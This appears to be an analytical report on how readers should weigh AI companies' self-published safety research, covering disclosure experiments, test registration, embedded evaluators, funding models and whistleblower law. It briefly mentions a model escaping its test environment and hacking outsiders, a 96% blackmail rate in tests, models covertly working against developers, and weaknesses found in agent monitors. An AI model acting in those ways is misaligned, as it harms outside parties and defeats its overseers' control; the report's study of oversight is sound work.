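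These counts don't show whether people believe the research, because people also cite papers to criticise them. When Bagchi and colleagues disputed the Facebook feed experiment, they added to its citations. The online attention score that Färber and Tampakis describe depends on how many people mention a paper, where they mention it and who they are, but not on whether they approve of it. Similarly, the huge audience for Coxon's resignation post doesn't show how many people agreed with him.

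Company papers may also attract attention for reasons unrelated to trust. Bak-Coleman and colleagues mention unique data, publicity campaigns and the characteristics of the researchers companies support, and say they can't tell which matters most. Timing may matter too, because early papers on a topic have longer to collect citations. Hagendorff and Meding found that company papers covered fashionable machine-learning topics about two years before academic papers did.

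A company that gets attention can still influence people who distrust it. In an experiment that Cain describes in his dissertation, 112 students saw a suggested figure 50% too high or 50% too low before estimating quantities such as the population of the United States. Some also read a warning that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The suggested figures strongly affected the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. If the same is true of AI, a company's estimate of its energy use could influence what readers consider normal, even if they doubt the estimate.

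### Doctors and funding statements

The best-known experiment on trust is *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim and colleagues, 2012). According to NEJM Clinician, 269 American specialists in internal medicine read summaries of trials of three imaginary drugs, for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and the funding disclosure in its summary. The summary named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) as the funder, named a drug company with financial ties to the lead author, or didn't mention a funder.

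The doctors recognised good methods. MDedge reports that their odds of saying they would prescribe a drug were 36% lower after a trial of low rigour than after one of medium rigour. But company funding put them off almost as much. It lowered the odds by 32% compared with a summary that mentioned no funder, and by half compared with NIH funding. (The differences in probability are smaller than these differences in odds.) Company funding reduced their willingness to prescribe about as much for rigorous trials as for weak ones.

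Kesselheim and colleagues were concerned by the doctors' scepticism. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012) quotes their view that a trial's rigour, "not its funding disclosure, should be a primary determinant of its credibility". An editorial in the same journal, NEJM, also criticised the scepticism, while *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on the journal's blog, defended it.

It is reasonable to discount the results of rigorous company trials somewhat, since the Cochrane review found that standard quality checks miss the bias in them. But this doesn't show whether the doctors discounted them by the right amount.

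The participants also knew that Kesselheim and colleagues were studying the effect of funding, so they may have given the answer they thought a careful doctor should give. Researchers hid the purpose of two later experiments and found no clear evidence that participants gave industry-funded research less weight.

Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, asked 354 French general practitioners to each read one summary of a real company-funded trial. On a scale from 0 to 10, the doctors' confidence in the conclusions was 0.2 points higher when the summary named the funder (95% confidence interval −0.6 to 1.0). It was 0.4 points lower when the summary also listed the authors' conflicts of interest (−1.3 to 0.4). Neither difference was statistically significant, but the study was designed to detect only large effects.

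In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) gave 395 Dutch psychiatrists a summary of a trial of an invented antipsychotic. The psychiatrists rated the trial's credibility at 4.64 out of 10 when the summary disclosed company funding and 4.76 when it didn't, though they later agreed strongly (8.0 out of 10) that a drug company can influence a study's results. The trial's outcome affected their ratings more than its funding did. They rated its credibility at 4.29 when the new drug beat the existing one and 5.10 when it didn't.

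So doctors may believe that funding matters but forget to consider it unless reminded. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the experiments also differed in country, speciality and the summaries they used.

### Peer reviewers

Peer reviewers are a more important audience, because they help decide what other people get to read. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on reviewers at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Over nearly four years, the researchers randomly chose which reviewers would see the authors' declarations of interest. The reviewers didn't know who the authors were, and some reviewers of a paper could see the declarations while others couldn't.

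Seeing the declarations barely changed reviewers' scores. For papers with a declared conflict, reviewers who saw the declaration gave an average score of 2.96 out of 5, and those who didn't gave 2.85. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was −0.05 to 0.26. Editors at the journal had said they would need a difference of about 0.4 points to change their decision on a paper, so the result rules out a drop large enough to affect those decisions.

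"Conflict" here was broad enough to include a government grant, and only 115 of the 525 papers with a declared conflict reported commercial funding. But scores for those 115 were also nearly identical with the declaration (2.88) and without it (2.85), though this comparison is less precise.

Most of the reviewers remembered seeing the declarations, and they strongly believed they could correct for a conflict of interest once they knew about it. John and colleagues point out that nobody had told the reviewers how. A reviewer who learns that a company paid for a study could ask for more data, examine the methods more closely or recommend rejection, and journals don't tell reviewers which to do.

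A more favourable interpretation of the result is that the reviewers judged each paper on its merits. But they could not detect selective publication from the paper alone. They would need to ask what other studies the researchers had done.

### How disclosure affects the person who makes it

Disclosing a conflict of interest may also change how an expert behaves. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore studied this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) using jars of coins. According to Cain's dissertation, 147 students acted as either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested its value to an estimator, who saw it for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high.

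| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value suggested by advisers | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess by estimators | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of estimators' errors | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers exaggerated more when the estimator knew about their conflict of interest. They may have expected the estimator to discount their advice and raised it to compensate, or they may have felt less guilty because they had given a warning. Estimators moved further from the advice after a disclosure, but not enough to make up for the extra exaggeration.

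The jars were worth $18.16 on average, so the average guess of estimators who received disclosures was almost exactly right. This was partly luck, since students tended to undervalue the jars and the inflated advice pushed their guesses up. Their individual guesses were further from the truth than those of estimators who received no disclosure. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) included a similar experiment with house prices, in which people had better information. Estimators again earned less when advisers disclosed a conflict than when they hid it.

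Other researchers have found that disclosure makes advisers more honest. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. Advisers knew the narrow range that contained the right answer, and the people they advised could often catch or punish anyone who went outside it. Real experts usually make judgement calls, where they can be biased without lying or even noticing. Cain is defending his own results, but the distinction between lying and bias is useful.

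If a company misreports a released model's score on a public test, outsiders can repeat the test and embarrass it, so disclosing a conflict of interest might encourage honesty. Disclosure is more likely to backfire when a company judges an unreleased model safe enough, because outsiders can't easily prove that the judgment was too lenient. However, a researcher writing for expert readers has more reputation to lose than a student guessing the value of coins in an experiment.

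Disclosure can also put pressure on the person receiving the advice. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which some advisers recommended the worse of two prize draws because they would benefit from it. Fifty-two percent of people followed the bad advice when advisers hid their interest, and 81% did when advisers disclosed it, even though disclosure made people trust the advice less. People didn't want to seem to accuse the adviser of dishonesty, and the effect weakened when they could choose in private. This pressure is therefore a greater concern for officials who meet company researchers in person than for someone reading a paper at home.

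### What we know about AI companies

Polls show that many people distrust AI companies, but the questions are rarely about research. The Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2024 how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 59% said little or none. The figure was 55% among AI experts overall, 60% among those at universities and 39% among those at private companies. Working for a company may make experts trust companies more, or experts who distrust companies may choose to work elsewhere.

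In another Pew survey that year, 76% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests. Researchers at AI companies are both scientists and company employees, so neither poll shows how much the public trusts them. Both polls also predate the 2026 hacking incidents, which may have changed people's views.

An experiment could settle some of this by showing people the same safety claim and varying whether it came from a company, a university, a government or a former employee. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta ran the closest published study, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025). They showed 2,142 Americans messages about AI's effect on the environment, from either a scientist or a journalist, and measured beliefs on a scale from −100 to 100. Positive messages raised people's opinion of AI's effect by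 about 20 points with either source. Negative messages lowered it by 28 points when they came from a scientist and 30 when they came from a journalist.

This doesn't show that people would believe a company as readily. None of the messages came from a company, and even the journalists were reporting scientists' findings.

Focus groups provide some evidence of how the public judges company sources. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how a message-testing firm tried out arguments for AI safety rules in July and August 2026. At first, the firm told people to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The firm then replaced the warnings with an account of the OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and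 hacked outsiders, and this argument persuaded people much more.

OpenAI had disclosed that incident itself, so information from a company can be persuasive, at least when it describes something that has happened rather than something that might. But the focus groups weren't a controlled experiment. The firm changed other parts of the script at the same time, and we don't know whether participants realised that OpenAI had disclosed the incident.

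### Believing too much and too little

Readers can trust company research too much or too little. They may accept a company's claim because nobody else has the data, even though a wrong claim is harder to expose when outsiders can't check it against the data. They may also dismiss sound work because of who paid for it. For example, it would have been a mistake to reject Google's correction of the 2019 carbon estimate because Google funded it.

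Suppose a reader thinks a new model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and its developer reports that it is safe. The reader guesses that the company would report this 75% of the time if the model were safe, and 40% of the time if it were dangerous, because its tests were weak or it decided close calls in its own favor. The report should then raise the reader's probability that the model is safe from 50% to about 65%, whereas a reader who took it at face value would be nearly certain.

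Now suppose the developer reports that the model is dangerous. If it would report this 40% of the time when the model was dangerous and 5% of the time when it wasn't, the probability of danger rises from 50% to about 89%. A reader who thinks companies use alarming reports as advertising might replace the 5% with 20%, which gives about 67%. Much of the argument over whether AI companies exaggerate danger is about this rate of false alarms, which nobody has measured.

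Too much distrust of a reassuring report may lead to unnecessary tests or a delayed product, but people who distrust a warning too much may ignore a real danger.

Both critics and defenders of technology companies tend to discount company research when it suits them. The school districts suing Meta rely on the company's own study, Project Mercury. If it had found that Facebook made people happier, the districts would probably have objected that Meta was studying itself. Meta was strict about the flaws in that study, but it had overstated the findings of the election experiments, which were more favorable to it.

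A critic may quote Anthropic's 96% blackmail rate as fact while dismissing the company's reassuring tests as public relations. David Sacks did the reverse by treating Anthropic's warnings as a bid to influence regulation. His suspicion would be more persuasive from someone equally wary of companies' claims about the benefits of AI, since those claims also affect regulation and sales.

Readers can sometimes give more credit to findings that hurt the company without being inconsistent, but this doesn't justify a lower standard for the methods behind those findings. For example, if a test is too artificial to show that a model is safe, it is also too artificial to show how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

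## Safeguards: disclosure, registration, outside evaluators and legal protection

Drug research relies mainly on disclosure and registration to keep sponsors honest. Frontier AI developers have gone further in one respect by letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. These evaluators learn far more than they could from published papers, but the companies still decide what the evaluators see and how much of it they may publish.

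### Disclosing interests

Disclosing hidden ties doesn't remove bias, but it helps readers know where to look for it. Leading journals ask authors to declare recent ties, but AI conferences were slower to do so. NeurIPS began requiring statements on funding and competing interests in 2020. Reviewers don't see these statements, because authors add them only to the final version to keep their identities hidden during review.

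Both sets of rules depend on authors' honesty and memory, and many of the social media papers discussed earlier left out disclosable ties. Disclosure also adds little to a system card, since readers already know the company wrote it. Disclosure is more useful when the tie is less obvious, as with a professor who has a company grant.

The research institute RAND used a stricter procedure for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which ranks ways of making AI systems more secure. Three of the twelve authors work for Irregular, which tests AI developers' security, and two of them own shares in it. A fourth co-founded a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The paper's disclosure statement lists the recommendations that could bring these companies business. RAND gave reviewers the whole statement before they read the paper, and asked them whether the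 methods could have favoured the authors' companies and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

Reviewers had good reason to check. Irregular's business is security testing, and its staff helped design the interviews and workshop behind the ranking, which placed specifications for security testing second among the most cost-effective priorities. The experts who did the ranking may well have ranked those specifications as highly without Irregular's involvement. The statement doesn't include the reviewers' answers, and it omits an author who works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products.

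Gekker and colleagues cite research showing that reviewers examine a paper more closely when they know about a conflict of interest, but the medical journal experiment described in the previous section found almost no change in reviewers' scores. RAND's procedure might work better because reviewers were told what to look for, although nobody seems to have tested this.

### Registering tests in advance

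Registration targets selective publication and switched outcomes. It probably made drug trials harder to spin, though the evidence is only suggestive. Before running a safety test, an AI developer would register the model version, the test, the number of attempts the model gets, the tools it can use, and the score that would count as dangerous. The developer would then publish the result whatever it was, and anyone could see if a registered test had no result.

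If a company published its test questions in advance, a model might encounter them in training. A fairly easy solution is for the company to file a sealed, dated plan and open it after the test. Deciding what counts as a test is harder. Developers automatically test many intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, so a rule that covered every run could produce thousands of entries that nobody reads.

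Private pilot tests are the most serious weakness of registration. If a model is dangerous and a company privately tries ten reasonable tests, each with an independent 70% chance of detecting the danger, there is a 97% chance that the model passes at least one of them (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The company can then register that test, run it again on the same model, and probably get another pass. Everything it published would be true, and the plan would predate the registered run. Drug companies can run pilots too, but they need patients and months of work, while an AI company may need only an afternoon of computing.

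Registration would therefore work much better if someone outside the company could see the logs of earlier runs. This partly began in November 2026, when OpenAI agreed to let in evaluators who had announced what they would examine. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions about whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Readers will notice if Apollo leaves one out of its reports without explanation.

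### Evaluators inside the company

An outside evaluator can catch lenient judgements and missing results if the company shows it the unpublished evidence. Until recently, evaluators often received only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage couldn't have caught OpenAI's hacking incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators are meant to catch such problems during development, using access to systems and staff similar to what an employee has.

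In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR such access (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Some of the conditions below come from the company's post as quoted in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of OpenAI's terms, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the others.

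| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Company laptops, office space and roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use | Selected models, records and staff, agreed for each project; Apollo has six people there for four months, and Transluce has six weeks |
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Apollo: whether models covertly work against their developers. METR: misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Transluce: the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire: what happens inside models during training |
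| Payment | METR accepts none, but uses free access to models | METR and Transluce accept none; OpenAI pays for Transluce's computing |
| Redaction | As announced, narrow categories such as customer data, legal advice and model designs; in METR's November report, any non-public information | Confidential or non-public information; Apollo says that an unfavourable finding is not reason enough |
| Delay | METR published a high-access assessment three weeks after the announcement | OpenAI can request one |
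| Veto | None | None over a whole report, but Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |

OpenAI's terms are narrower than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he said evaluators would get "employee-like access". Transluce says its access isn't comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), pointing out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If someone who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

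Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently. It is reasonable to stop evaluators from repeating rumors, but they need to talk to staff partly because staff know about studies that left no public trace, and those are the hardest to verify independently. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

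Goodfire's arrangement is the least like an audit. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models, though Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work and adds that OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. The work could be valuable for safety, but it shouldn't count as an independent check.

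METR has the longest record of the outside evaluators. In two three-week exercises in 2026, its staff found new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents, according to METR's *Updates*. Four developers took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR said it had noted every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

METR's later work for Anthropic has been less transparent. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. That is a better reason than avoiding embarrassment, and keeping such methods secret might even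 be good for safety, but readers still have to trust METR on much of the argument.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, METR researcher Cotra (2026) argued that outsiders should have to trust only evaluators' honesty, not their judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish only verdicts, nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, and companies can choose the friendly one.

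A power to block publication can matter even if the company doesn't use it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But they knew about the veto when writing, and we can't tell whether it made them more cautious. The newer terms are an improvement for this reason.

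### How independent are the evaluators?

METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction. In the six months to August 2026, it raised about $71 million in commitments. But it uses large amounts of free access to companies' models, and it can't do embedded work without the companies' permission. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally, and METR meets the financial part more easily than the operational part.

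*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to grant. Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, but a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

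Gyges is right about authority, but the criticism about independence goes too far. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic on an important point, as the example at the end of this section shows. Social ties may still affect METR's judgment in close cases, and the experiments on motivated reasoning suggest that its staff wouldn't notice.

The other evaluators also have ties. Apollo has written several papers with OpenAI, which many journals would expect authors to disclose, and it markets a monitoring tool called Watcher. People also move between companies and evaluators. Tom Cunningham, for example, left OpenAI's economics team and now works at METR. Moves from a company to an evaluator can help, because former employees know where to look. The greater worry is an evaluator who hopes for a job at the company, where an employee's shares could be worth millions. OpenAI's protocols for assessors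 include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Similarly, US rules bar an accounting firm from auditing a listed company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit for the firm within the previous year.

### Pooled money and company grants

Pooled funding is meant to counter industrial selection by taking the choice of researchers away from the company. The usual model is the Health Effects Institute in Boston, founded in 1980 to study air pollution from vehicles. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the makers of vehicles and engines have traditionally each paid about half of its core budget. One committee of scientists chooses the studies, and a separate committee reviews the results. The institute publishes the results with the reviewers' commentary, whether or not the results please its sponsors.

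The institute's best-known work settled a dispute about soot. In 1993, Harvard researchers reported that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted of six American cities than in the least polluted. Industry groups attacked the study when the government used it to justify stricter limits, and the researchers wouldn't publish their participants' private health data. Both sides agreed to let the institute review the study. It recruited a new team, gave them the data, and in 2000 published their estimate of 28%. Vehicle makers had helped fund this work, and its result supported regulating them.

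The institute has also corrected its own research. In 2002 a team it funded found that a default setting in their statistical software had exaggerated the link between daily pollution and deaths. The corrected estimate was about a third lower, and the institute published the new analyses the following year.

The institute's reanalysis had let only one chosen team check the data, which did not satisfy some critics. In 2013 Republicans on the House science committee subpoenaed the data behind the Harvard study, arguing that the public should be able to check research used to justify regulation. The arrangement is also slow, since the reanalysis took about three years and an AI developer may replace its models several times in that period. A joint fund works only while both sides keep paying.

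AI has no close equivalent. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a joint AI Safety Fund of just over $10 million in 2023 with several philanthropists, but the government wasn't a co-sponsor. More often a company runs its own grants or collaborations. In June 2026 OpenAI launched an Economic Research Exchange, through which outside economists study AI's effects on work and business using OpenAI's tools and data (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI said it would choose which proposals to accept.

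| | Health Effects Institute | OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays or provides resources | Government and many competing companies | One company |
| Who chooses the projects | An independent committee of scientists | OpenAI |
| What counts in the choice | Priorities the institute sets after hearing from its sponsors and others | Rigour, feasibility and fit with the Exchange's priorities, among other things |
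| What researchers work with | Usually data from public sources or their own experiments | OpenAI's tools and datasets |

The economists may well produce the "credible, independent evidence" that OpenAI says it is aiming for. But OpenAI picks the projects, sets the priorities and takes part in the work through its own economics team, which Cunningham had criticised nine months earlier. OpenAI could end up with a one-sided set of studies without interfering with anyone's results, by choosing proposals about productivity over proposals about lost jobs. A list of the rejected proposals would show whether it had done so.

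The Exchange has one advantage over pooled funding, which is access to company data. Even a fund with a perfect committee could not make OpenAI hand over records of how people use ChatGPT. It would be better for an independent committee to choose the projects and for the company to commit in advance to supplying data for them.

### Protection for people who speak up, and access to data

Whistleblower laws target suppression by giving employees a way to report findings that the company won't publish and by making it riskier for the company to punish them for doing so.

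California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk". The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report. A catastrophic risk is the risk of an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

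SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act. It doesn't cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators. Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026, had been METR's technical contact. Whatever the truth about his dismissal, the law doesn't clearly protect a researcher who tells METR more than the company would like.

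The European Union protects more people. Since August 2026, its general whistleblower directive has protected employees, contractors and former staff who report breaches of the EU AI Act. It also protects people who go public in some circumstances, for instance when the authorities failed to act on an earlier report, but it only covers reports about breaches of the law.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress in May 2025. The bill covers contractors and former workers and prevents companies from making people sign away its protections.

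None of these laws would do much to protect the researcher in the earlier example who finds that a chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who write in broken English. The finding might embarrass the company without being catastrophic or illegal. Most of the disputes described in this report were about such findings.

Outsiders would depend less on whistleblowers if they could study the data themselves. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. This rule covers a chatbot only if it counts as one of those services and the European Commission designates it. The companies covered don't always cooperate. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing researchers' access to public data. Chatbot conversations are also more private than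 most social media posts, so researchers would probably have to study them on secure computers and publish only totals.

### A checklist for reading a company study

Readers can check which of these safeguards a study has been through. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 is a good example because METR saw the private version. The answers below concern the report's section on the risks of using AI to automate AI research. They draw on METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), which compares the public and private wording.

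| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which answer would suit the company? | That the risk was low and its models hadn't crossed its early-warning threshold |
| Who set the threshold? | Anthropic |
| Has an outsider seen the unpublished evidence? | Yes, METR read the private report and a large amount of other internal data |
| Did the company pay the outsider, or control what it published? | METR took no payment, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
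| Does the outsider agree? | On the low risk of catastrophe, yes; but METR thinks the models may already have crossed the threshold |
| Do the public conclusions match the evidence? | Not entirely |

Anthropic said in its public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

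Readers have fairly good reason to accept that these models posed little risk of catastrophe, since an outsider with access to the private evidence reached the same conclusion. They should treat the speed-up as about twofold, with a real chance that it was higher. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it made an uncertain estimate near the threshold sound like a clear pass.
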